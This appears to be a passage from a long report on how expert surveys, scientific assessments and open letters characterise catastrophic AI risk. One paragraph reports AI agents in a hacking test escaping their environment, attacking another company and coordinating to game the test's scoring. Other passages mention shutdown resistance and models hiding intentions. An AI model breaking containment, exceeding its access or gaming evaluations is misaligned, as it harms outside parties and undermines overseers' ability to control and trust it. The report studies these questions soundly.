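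Some groups replied less often than others. Women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who took their first degree in Asia also replied less often, but they gave higher probabilities of catastrophe, so their lower response rate would have lowered the result. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks the fourth survey probably had too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the venues where the survey gets its addresses.

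A response rate of 10% isn't unusual for an email survey of this size. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys by Hamilton (2003), in which the expected rate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations was about 10%. A rate this low is still a reason to treat 51% as a rough figure and to read little into its being just over half.

A self-selected audience can give a very different answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked nearly the same question of people who had come to an event about AI catastrophe at Harvard University. Their median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%. These attendees are not typical of AI researchers or of the general public.

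### What a poll of 103 researchers can show

Cybernews, an online publication, polled 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that anyone who had published or contributed to work on AI or machine learning could take part, and that preprints (papers that have not been peer reviewed) counted. Almost 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, and Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that another 15.7% wanted to suspend it temporarily. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half favoured "slowing or stopping".

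The 55% figure accurately describes the 103 people Cybernews surveyed, but it is weak evidence about researchers in general. Even if Cybernews had picked them at random from the whole field, the margin of error would have been about ten points either way, so the true share could easily have been under half.

The difference between this 55% and the 34% who preferred a slower pace in the AI Impacts survey also doesn't show that researchers changed their minds. Cybernews asked a different question of a different sample, and did so a few weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives.

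The poll shows that published researchers hold a wide range of views. Of the 103 researchers, 37.9% thought malicious use was the main danger of the next ten years, and 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. The poll defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches a well-educated person across many intellectual tasks, and 22.3% thought it already existed. These results are enough to refute the claim that no serious researcher is worried, or that all of them are, but not to support quoting a percentage in a headline.

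### A Delphi panel on 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by researchers at MIT and elsewhere, describes a Delphi panel in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025. The experts judged 18 of the risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual. Even assuming practical countermeasures, they put five above 10%: dangerous AI capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power.

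IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the experts came from 37 countries and worked in universities, industry, government and civil society. It adds that many risk management frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable.

However, the panel used "catastrophe" much more broadly than most people would. The term covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Hurricane Katrina caused more than $100 billion of damage in 2005. An expert could therefore expect several AI catastrophes by 2030 without believing that AI would kill anyone. The study provides good evidence that informed people expect serious trouble soon, but very little evidence about whether they expect extinction or permanent loss of control.

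The experts also disagreed about priorities. When each named three top concerns, only 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common answer, and 23.5% chose concentration of power, the second most common. If they had picked three of the 24 risks at random, about 12.5% would have chosen each risk, so even the leading concern was named only about twice as often as expected by chance. A Delphi panel is meant to help experts converge when they have reasons to, but their views were still widely scattered after three rounds of reading each other's reasons.

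### Why argument did not close the gap

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament for experts on global dangers and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at forecasting world events. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2023) report in *Forecasting Existential Risks* that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The two groups remained far apart even after months of exchanging arguments, with rewards for persuading each other. IDM mentions only a figure near 3%, which makes it sound as if the two groups agreed.

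The institute then tried to find out why. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. After weeks of discussion, the worried group still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. The researchers asked them to look for cruxes, questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their minds about the longer term. Participants expected one of the best cruxes to narrow the roughly 20-point gap by about one percentage point.

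This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that evidence from the next few years will produce agreement. But the groups' estimates were much closer, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group, when the researchers asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a collapse in human well-being. The sceptics also saw a risk from AI, but they mostly expected the world to change more slowly and wanted stronger evidence before forecasting a catastrophe this century.

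Disagreement between camps is also only part of the uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the variation in experts' forecasts of AI progress came from disagreement between people, and about half from each person's own uncertainty. Experts would therefore still be unsure even if they all adopted the same central forecast. Most of these forecasts also fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were predicting.

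Another explanation is that many AI experts don't know the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 of them and found that those least familiar with ideas from AI safety were also the least concerned. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI system with almost any goal has reason to seek certain things, such as staying switched on. Still, 78% of respondents thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

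Reading more about AI safety might not make the sceptics worry. People who are already worried are more likely to read about it, which could explain Field's correlation. In addition, the AI Impacts respondents who had barely thought about the topic gave the same median as everyone else, and several of the best-known sceptics know the arguments very well.

### The sceptics' case

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, doubts that today's approach can lead to human-level intelligence. He thinks large language models, which learn by predicting text, have no proper model of the physical world and cannot really plan. He also argues that their errors accumulate. If each step of an answer has a 1% chance of going wrong and the system can never recover, a hundred-step answer is right 37% of the time and a thousand-step answer is almost never right.

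One reply to LeCun is that a system can recover from errors if it checks its own work, as people do. Results so far count against his argument. The United Nations panel reported that the software tasks leading systems can complete have kept getting longer, and according to the L.A. Times, AI systems have answered mathematical problems that went unsolved for decades. Both results would be hard to explain if errors simply piled up. But neither shows that language models understand the physical world, and just over half of the Cybernews respondents thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough.

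LeCun also makes an argument that doesn't depend on his being right about language models. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. They argued that humans have that desire because they evolved as social animals competing for status, and that engineers have no reason to build it into a machine. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and others reply with an argument called instrumental convergence, which holds that even a machine with no desire to dominate may still resist being switched off, because it can't finish its task if it is off.

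In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, AI agents at OpenAI got out of their isolated environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack, mostly to learn how the test scored them and to game it, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The agents showed no wish to rule anyone, as LeCun and Zador can point out, but they broke into another company anyway, so the absence of that wish is less reassuring than it was in 2019. The incident was recoverable, unlike the irreversible loss of control that people fear most.

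Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, accept that AI may become very important but expect it to spread over decades, as electricity did. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that new abilities matter only once organisations adopt them. It expects adoption to take time because people must change how they work and regulators are cautious about dangerous uses, and it argues that society can use that time to build defences. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather rely on monitoring, limits on what systems may access and other ordinary controls than on giving a machine the right values.

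Critics reply that slow adoption does not protect against a system that causes harm before anyone adopts it. The Hugging Face attack supports their argument because it began in a company's own test. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the containment was poor and that they recommend better containment. The evidence on adoption is mixed. The L.A. Times reports that businesses had begun using agents to contact suppliers and negotiate contracts, but according to Portfolio, experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected generative AI to assist with only 18% of American working hours by 2030.

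Narayanan and Kapoor also object to the surveys themselves. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that forecasters have no sound basis for estimating existential risk from AI. They say there are no similar past events to count, nobody has a theory to calculate the risk from, as astronomers do for asteroids, and nobody has shown that anyone's judgement about such events is reliable. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute makes the related point that scientific claims must be open to disproof.

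AI Impacts largely concedes that the numbers are unreliable and recommends treating them as rough estimates. It argues that governments are guessing about the future whether or not they admit it, since even a decision to do nothing assumes something about the danger. People also used to say that nobody who worked in AI was worried, and the surveys show that this is false. These arguments seem right, but they support a much weaker claim than a probability of 10%. They justify investigating the risk but don't establish how much to give up to reduce it.

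Other sceptics doubt particular routes to disaster. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News that building a pathogen takes many steps in the right order and under the right conditions, and that the most likely result is failure. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied that a much smarter system might trick a person into doing the laboratory work. The difficulty Xing describes makes any one attempt less likely to succeed, but it offers less protection if AI systems get better at correcting failed experiments or if many people try.

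### Does the agreement indicate knowledge?

Experts can agree because they know something, or because they share an interest, follow a fashion or fear their colleagues. In *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), the philosopher Boaz Miller argues that a consensus deserves trust when knowledge is the best explanation for it. He proposes three tests: the experts should mean the same things by their terms and share basic standards, evidence from different methods should support the same conclusion, and the experts should be socially diverse enough that a common interest or prejudice is unlikely to explain their agreement.

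AI researchers often use the same terms to mean different things. Some think AGI already exists while others think it needs a breakthrough, and "catastrophe" can mean anything from an expensive hurricane to human extinction. Two researchers who both answer "10%" may therefore be estimating the probability of different events. A survey organiser could fix part of this by defining each outcome and its deadline, and by asking separately about extinction and disempowerment.

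The result of Miller's evidence test depends on the claim. Laboratory experiments and the July attack support the claim that AI systems sometimes get around the limits people set for them. The claim that such behaviour will grow into permanent loss of control rests mainly on theoretical arguments and extrapolation from present trends. Researchers who accept this second claim may be right, but their agreement adds little to those arguments, because most of them rely on the same ones.

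The worried researchers' case is strongest on diversity. AI Impacts compared people in industry with academics, and people who had studied in America, Europe and Asia, and found a median of at least 5% in every group it checked. If researchers talked about danger only to make their employers' products sound powerful, we would expect academics to give much lower numbers than people in industry, but their median was also at least 5%. The field is not diverse in every respect, since only about one in ten of the researchers AI Impacts invited were women.

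## Writing a scientific assessment that governments can use

Surveys show how many researchers are worried, but a minister also needs to know what evidence they have and which parts other experts dispute. A scientific assessment is a report in which a group of experts with an official mandate states what is known, how certain it is, and where experts disagree. Any group of professors can review the evidence on AI, but governments find it harder to ignore a review they asked for and helped set up.

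Whoever sets up an assessment has to decide who picks the authors, who has final say over the text, and whether governments must approve it. They also have to set a schedule and rules for recording disagreement and giving policy advice. Many of these decisions are about how much speed and frankness to give up so that governments will accept the result.

### How the IPCC reaches agreement

The IPCC gives governments an unusual amount of control. According to Bommasani, governments and other organisations first nominate experts, and a bureau then chooses among them for their expertise and for a balance of regions, sexes, institutions and disciplines. The authors work in three groups, which cover the physical science, the effects of warming, and ways to limit it. They settle each point by discussing it until they agree, rather than by voting, and if they can't agree, they may describe the competing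 interpretations.

The IPCC also has a fixed vocabulary for uncertainty. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, and "very likely" at least 90%. So when the IPCC wrote that doubling carbon dioxide would likely cause 1.5 to 4.5 °C of warming, it allowed up to about a one-in-three chance that the true figure was outside that range. Without such a scale, two authors can agree on the word "likely" even though one means 55% and the other 95%.

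Government delegates then go through the summary for policymakers line by line. Pouget and colleagues report that 195 governments have to approve it. The scientists can reject wording that contradicts the full report, so it is easier for delegates to remove a true statement than to add a false one. In 2014, delegates removed graphs comparing the growth of emissions in richer and poorer countries, which then appeared only in the full report.

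Scientists accept government approval of IPCC text because a government that has approved a sentence cannot easily disown it at the next negotiation. Pouget and colleagues credit the procedure with getting IPCC findings directly into national and international policies.

Other UN bodies give governments less control. UNSCEAR, the UN committee on atomic radiation, lets governments supply data and comment on drafts but not approve the final report. The General Assembly then acknowledges the report in a resolution. Pouget and colleagues think this works partly because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee stays away from economics and safety standards. AI changes much faster than radiation science, and governments have far greater economic and security interests in it.

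### Three assessments of AI

The British government commissioned the International AI Safety Report in 2023 and gave its chair, Yoshua Bengio, full editorial control. More than 70 people contributed to the interim version of May 2024 (Bengio, *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*). The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Governments nominate people to an advisory panel, which can comment on drafts, but the writers decide what to include. Ireland's representative thought the interim version "excessively negative" in tone, according to Pouget and colleagues. The representative could put that objection on record but, unlike a delegate to the IPCC, could not hold up the text.

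The General Assembly established the UN panel by resolution in August 2025, according to CADE. Shein (2026) reports in *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’* that the 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates. The Assembly appointed them for three years. They first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online.

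Governments do not edit the UN panel's text, but they chose its subject. The resolution limits the panel to non-military matters, so its members left out autonomous weapons and any military aspects of chemical and biological misuse. The panel's report therefore cannot cover every way AI could cause mass death, however frank its members are.

The Singapore Consensus is narrower. It was meant to record agreement on what researchers should study, such as tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested, not on how dangerous AI is. It came out of a conference that Singapore organised in April 2025 and repeated in May 2026. The second edition, dated July 2026, had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and government safety institutes.

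This makes it much easier to get rivals to take part. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 20% can both want better tests, and a company risks little by saying so. But agreeing on a list of research topics doesn't oblige anyone to fund the research or use the results. The contributors noted that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, which suggests that companies sometimes know how to build safeguards but lack a reason to use them.

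| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | Singapore Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the authors | A bureau, from nominees of governments and organisations | The chair leads the writers, and governments nominate advisers | The General Assembly appoints 40 experts | Contributors come through a conference organised by Singapore |
| Who controls the text | Scientists, with governments for the summary | The chair and writers | The members | Lead writers and a steering committee |
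| Government approval | Line by line, for the summary | None | None | None, though officials contribute |
| Disagreement | Fixed terms for likelihood, rival interpretations | The text describes it, and advisers can object | "Broad consensus", without names of doubters | The authors look for topics on which people agree |
| Policy recommendations | None | None | None, by mandate | Research priorities only |
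| Frequency | Every five to seven years | Yearly, with interim updates | Yearly, with briefs on single topics | 2025 and 2026 |

None of the four is supposed to recommend policies. Bengio said the 2024 interim version made no recommendations, "as requested". If a report on loss of control also called for a halt to development, governments opposed to a halt would have a reason to attack its evidence.

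It is hard to describe a problem for 40 pages without hinting at a solution. In a passage about chatbots and young people, the UN panel's members wrote that "legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems." A government that opposes regulating AI companies could reasonably read that as a recommendation.

Bengio gives his own opinions outside the assessment. In an interview for Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, he said that people pay too little attention to how politicians might use AI to increase their hold on power. Keeping such opinions separate from the assessment is sensible, but journalists do not always do so.

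### What they assert about loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., 2025) described loss of control as a set of "hypothetical future scenarios". For it to happen, some future systems would need abilities well beyond those of systems at the time, and would have to use them to undermine control, either because somebody designed them to or because of a technical fault. The report found only "modest advancement" towards such abilities since May 2024. It said that expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control "varies greatly", and that some experts took outcomes as severe as human extinction seriously.

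In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues saw no immediate risk of loss of control and could not tell whether one would develop. So both editions treat loss of control as possible and leave open how likely it is.

The UN panel was firmer about the weaknesses of present safeguards. It wrote in its report that the risk of losing control of AI agents "grows significantly" as people give them more freedom to act, and that current oversight cannot manage this risk adequately, partly because nobody has a reliable way to detect a model that is hiding its abilities or intentions. The panel described keeping agents controllable as an unsolved problem. It was more tentative about the consequences, writing that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods of managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", without giving a probability or date.

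News reports made the panel sound more definite. The journalist Olivia Le Poidevin quoted Bengio, who also co-chairs the panel, as saying that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities increase. Her article attributed this warning to the panel as a whole, and Shein presented it as the report's conclusion. The sentence is not in the report, though the members wrote that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions".

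This is a much weaker claim, since an agent can violate its instructions without causing a catastrophe, for example by deleting the wrong folder. Bengio's version is a reasonable inference, because if nobody can be sure that a very capable agent will follow instructions, nobody can be sure it will follow the instruction to do no harm. Still, anyone who quotes it should attribute it to Bengio and not to 40 scientists.

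Neither sentence means that catastrophe is likely, since the absence of a guarantee is compatible with a probability of 50% or of one in a billion. An airline can't guarantee that tomorrow's flight will land safely either, but it can point to millions of flights that did. AI researchers have no such record for systems more capable than today's, and no accepted theory to replace it. So the informative part of Bengio's claim is that nobody can yet show that the risk is low. A sceptic can reply that nobody has shown it to be high, and that governments that waited for guarantees would never allow any new technology. Both points are correct, and how to respond to them depends on who should bear the burden of proof, which is not a scientific question.

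### What consensus writing leaves out

In 2007 the climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues published an article in *Science* called *The Limits of Consensus*. They accepted that consensus had helped convince governments that people were warming the planet. But they argued that consensus focuses attention on the expected outcome and may play down or exclude more extreme possibilities, which policymakers also need to hear about.

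In 2007, the IPCC projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 cm by the end of the century. The range left out any rapid acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica into the sea, because the IPCC's scientists did not understand the process well enough to agree on a number. They noted this in the report, but the range was easier to remember than the caveat. In 2013, the IPCC partly allowed for faster ice flow and, using different emissions scenarios, projected a rise of 26 to 82 cm.

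An agreed text can leave out a minority view even when everyone acts in good faith. Suppose nine experts put the chance of some disaster at 1% and a tenth puts it at 30%. All ten can accept the sentence "the risk is small but real", and perhaps nine would object to anything stronger. But if a minister gives each expert equal weight, the average is 3.9%, nearly four times what most of them believe, and the difference comes from the one expert whose view the text leaves out. Leaving her out does no harm if she is wrong, but the minister cannot judge that without knowing that she disagrees and why.

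Governments can add to the bias when they also edit the text. Pouget and colleagues note that people have accused the IPCC of making its predictions of climate impacts too optimistic for the sake of political compromise. They expect this to be a particular danger when authors assign likelihoods to future scenarios. Most of what people want to know about extreme AI risk is how likely such scenarios are.

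The UN panel is less exposed because governments do not edit its work and its members do not have to be unanimous. According to its disclaimer, the panel's report represents "a broad consensus among its members", none of whom has to endorse every point. The members affirm "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings, where "unilateral" presumably means "unanimous". The disclaimer does not set a voting rule, so it is unclear how many objections it would take to remove a sentence.

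Still, 40 people from very different fields had about three months to agree on a text, and as a result they recorded disagreement unevenly. On the economy, they included forecasts ranging from AI adding less than 1% to productivity over ten years to a scenario in which output rises tenfold and wages fall sharply. They gave no comparable range of expert opinion on loss of control, so a reader doesn't learn that some experts consider human extinction plausible and others consider it implausible.

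A consensus text can leave out the expert who thinks the risk is zero as well as the one who thinks it is extreme, so the pressure does not always lead to understating danger. A chair with full editorial control can avoid this pressure, but readers may then suspect that the text gives the chair's own view, as Ireland's objection to the tone of the 2024 version suggests. Bengio's well-known concern about AI makes this suspicion easier to raise, whether or not it is fair.

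A partial remedy is to print the range of expert opinion alongside the agreed text. An assessment could, for example, report the highest and lowest quarters of answers to the AI Impacts survey and explain what evidence each group of respondents relies on. Sceptics and worried experts who disagree about the size of a risk can still agree on a fair description of their reasons.

### Keeping up with the technology

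Bengio's group found that even a yearly report was too slow, so they added shorter "Key Updates", as *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl) explains. The first came out in October 2025, nine months after the first full edition (AAP, *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*). The second, on technical safeguards and risk management, followed in November (Bengio 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025*). The next full edition was ready in time for a summit in India in February 2026.

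The UN panel also plans briefs on single topics between its annual reports, but its publications can still go out of date quickly. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the same month that the panel published its preliminary report, too late for the members to consider the attack.

Writing faster means using weaker sources. The IPCC relies on peer-reviewed research, and peer review can take a year or more. Much of the important work on AI is published without it, so Bengio's group uses some sources that no journal has reviewed. Bommasani reports that the writers decide whether such a source is good enough by judging its originality, its impact, and how open its authors are about their methods and limitations. This seems unavoidable, but it gives the writers more discretion than climate scientists have and gives critics more to complain about.

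Companies often hold the most recent evidence. The UN panel notes that government experts mainly receive the test results that developers choose to share. Pouget and colleagues suggest that trusted intermediaries, possibly the government AI safety institutes, collect data from companies and remove commercial secrets before passing it on. They add that companies may need an incentive to provide accurate data, such as a legal duty to report or protection from penalties for what they disclose.

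### Two tracks, or a conference of scientists

Pouget and colleagues concluded in August 2024 that no single body could be fast, rigorous and acceptable to every government, so they proposed two separate processes. The UN would run a broad assessment of AI's benefits and risks over a cycle of several years, with governments closely involved. A separate group of independent scientists would report at least once a year on the risks of the most advanced systems. The UN could formally ask for the scientists' reports and draw on them, but neither would have to wait for the other.

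They didn't find an ideal host for the faster report. The network of AI safety institutes had the technical knowledge, but it had few member countries, and China wasn't one of them. The OECD had long experience producing yearly reports, but its 38 members were mostly rich and aligned with the West. The International Science Council, which represents scientific bodies around the world, was more independent and more inclusive, but often had to raise money project by project.

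Governments have only partly followed the plan. The International AI Safety Report has continued much as Pouget and colleagues wanted the fast track to, but the UN chose a panel of independent scientists over a process led by governments, and gave it a broad range of subjects and a yearly deadline. Pouget and colleagues had warned that roughly this combination could dilute the content on AI risks and lose the political acceptance that comes from involving governments. The worry about dilution has some support, since the panel's members had to fit loss of control into a short report that also covers farming, schools, endangered languages and children's rights. But those subjects also give governments that care little about extinction a reason to read the report.

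Bommasani distinguishes between producing evidence, summarising it, and forming a consensus about it. He thinks Bengio's group summarises evidence well and should stick to that, but that nobody is doing the work of forming a consensus. He wants the NeurIPS conference to take this on, starting with small pilots that make room for debate and uncertainty. More than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024, and the conference could use its existing online paper-review system to collect and discuss opinions.

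NeurIPS would involve more AI researchers than a panel of 40, but it would do less to involve governments, whose participation gives the IPCC's summaries their political weight. The conference also depends heavily on funding from AI companies. Bommasani thinks it could manage this much as it manages conflicts of interest in peer review. But a reviewer with a conflict can pass the paper to someone else, whereas a statement on regulating AI companies would affect the employers of much of the audience.

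The two proposals also conflict, because Pouget and colleagues want several complementary efforts, while Bommasani argues that parallel attempts at consensus may fragment opinion. His worry seems justified if the results differ, since each government could then cite the one it prefers. Agreement among independent groups, however, would be stronger evidence than one group's conclusion. The three existing AI assessments are not independent. Bengio chairs one, co-chairs the second and sits on the steering committee of the third, and the UN panel cites his report repeatedly, including for the "evidence dilemma" that both describe. Their agreement should therefore count for less than that of three independent groups.

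### Which governments are behind them

Thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated advisers to the first edition of the International AI Safety Report. Bengio and colleagues count 29 countries and the same three organisations for the second. China took part in both editions, while the United States supported the first but declined to back the second. A British minister welcomed the second edition in the press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026), and the Australian government presents the report on its website. But nominating an adviser doesn't commit a government to the findings, because the advisers have no control over the text.

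The American position had been changing for some time. Bommasani recounts that Vice President Kamala Harris told the 2023 summit that the world should address "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to humanity as a whole. At the Paris summit in February 2025, her successor, J.D. Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Bommasani also thought President Trump's remarks to the UN in September 2025 might jeopardize the new scientific panel.

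In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2. The United States, whose companies lead the field, voted against, as did Paraguay. The panel still includes two Americans, as well as two Chinese members, because members serve as individuals. Germany, Japan and Spain helped pay for the secretariat.

The UN timed the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* for its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. On the report's web page, the UN described it as "a common scientific starting point for discussion" at the meeting. No government had to approve or endorse it. The report came out five days before the meeting opened, which gave delegates enough time to quote it in a speech but probably not to have their ministries' own experts check it. Before the meeting, the UN's page offered the full text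 only in English and French, with a summary in all six official languages.

Governments can also influence what the panel does next, because its members have promised to take account of the dialogue's outcomes and to accept new tasks from member states. The panel's first full annual report is due for the second dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

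## Wording a public statement and finding signatories

Anyone can draft a public statement in an afternoon, whereas scientific assessments take months of negotiation, but it is hard to decide how much the statement should include. People generally sign only if they accept every sentence, so each added claim or request tends to reduce the number of signatories. Suppose 70% of AI researchers agree that AI might cause human extinction, half of that group also want a pause in development, and half of those who want a pause would start it now. A statement containing only the claim about extinction could attract 70% of the field, while one containing all three points could attract 17.5%. However, a minister who read only the shorter statement wouldn't know what the signatories want her to do.

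### The pause letter and the 22-word statement

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. It also called for new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research. The risks it cited ranged from propaganda and lost jobs to machines that might eventually replace humanity.

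Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 early signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell also signed, but The Decoder found only three DeepMind researchers among the first signatories. The institute's page shows 31,810 signatures.

No leading company paused. Within days the institute had to explain, in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), that it was not asking for a halt to all AI research or to products already on the market. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the letter did lasting harm, because opponents have used it ever since to mock people who warn of extreme risks, as if they had all wanted that pause. This is one observer's impression, but anyone drafting a demanding statement has reason to consider how it could hurt later ones.

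Two months later another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, asked for much less. Its *Statement on AI Risk* is a single 22-word sentence, which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no probability, date, mechanism or policy. The heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, signed it, though none had signed the pause letter. Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and several Chinese scientists also signed the statement. The organisers checked each name by email or personal contact, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

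The organisers wanted to make it easier to talk about extinction and to create common knowledge, where everyone knows something, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. They seem to have had some success. The Carnegie Endowment reports that leading Chinese figures helped make AI safety a legitimate policy subject in China by signing the statement and attending the Bletchley summit. In a comment on *Statement on AI Extinction*, an online announcement of the statement, someone who gives talks to officials and business leaders says they almost always include a slide about it. But nobody can trace a particular law or safeguard to the 22-word statement, because the signatories did not ask for one.

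### Longer texts with fewer names

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues warned that people might irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems, possibly ending in human extinction. They asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They wanted developers to be responsible for proving that their plans keep risks acceptable, and governments to be ready to license or halt the most capable systems. Some rules would take effect automatically when AI reached certain abilities, so that people who disagreed about the speed of progress could still support them.

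A University of Oxford press release, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, introduces the paper's 25 authors as leading AI scientists, though they include the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. They describe their text as a "consensus paper" but acknowledge in the abstract that there is "a lack of consensus" about how exactly extreme risks arise and how to manage them. Both descriptions are accurate because the 25 authors agree with one another about questions that still divide the field. A reader who sees only the phrase "consensus paper" could easily assume that the whole field agrees.

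It is hard to say what the paper achieved. It came out the day before a summit in Seoul where 16 companies promised to publish safety plans with thresholds for dangerous abilities, much as it had recommended. But officials and companies must have negotiated those promises earlier, and Anthropic had adopted such a policy in September 2023. A draft of the paper had been public since October 2023, so it may have had some influence. The request that a third of research budgets go to safety has had less success. More than two years later, Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* still described the leading companies as "massively underinvesting" in it.

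Chinese and Western scientists have met five times since October 2023 at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and they sign a statement at the end of each meeting. In Venice in 2024, they discussed AI that surpasses human intelligence and called AI safety a global public good, as Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reported. In Shanghai in 2025, they called for red lines (limits that no AI system should cross) and for research into systems that are safe by design, according to *Special Edition* in the newsletter aisafetychina.

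In London in April 2026, the scientists concentrated on terrorists, criminals and other groups that might use AI for cyberattacks or to make pathogens. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research (2026) published their statement in Chinese and English. They asked for tests before powerful models are released, legally binding thresholds for delaying a release, and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They mentioned loss of control only briefly, as a later danger. Concentrating on these groups probably makes agreement easier, since neither government has to accept that its own companies or army are the problem.

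They also made a checkable forecast that groups with minimal capacity would gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year, by about April 2027. If this doesn't happen, the signatories will lose some credibility, a risk that signatories of the 22-word statement did not take.

Translation can also change a statement. The scientists put the stakes at "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" in English, but at hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in the official Chinese version. Their argument doesn't depend on these figures, but a bilingual signatory should compare the versions if two governments are meant to quote the same text.

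The scientists' agreement has not been enough to get their governments to agree. Tsinghua CISS, a centre for security studies in Beijing, notes that experts in these dialogues and others have already discussed many of the technical questions facing the United States and China. It considers the main remaining obstacle to be political.

### Consensus as a condition for going ahead

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until the public strongly supported going ahead and there was a "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control. Campaigners usually try to establish that experts agree on a danger before they ask for restraint. The statement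 instead makes expert agreement on safety a condition for lifting the ban.

If governments adopted the October 2025 text, disagreement among experts would keep the ban in place, and developers would have to convince the worried experts. Normally, opponents of restraint can cite such disagreement as a reason for governments to wait for better evidence. The statement leaves open how broad the scientific consensus must be and who would decide that it exists. If "broad" meant nine in ten, the quarter of respondents in the latest AI Impacts survey who put the chance of catastrophe at 25% or more could block superintelligence even if everyone else were satisfied.

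One reader of Zvi's blog asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met these conditions. Perhaps none has, but most technologies could not plausibly kill everyone. Regulators already require drug companies to show that a medicine is acceptably safe before selling it, but they judge this from the company's trials and don't wait for the whole medical profession to agree. The *Science* paper is closer to this model because it proposes that regulators assess each developer's evidence.

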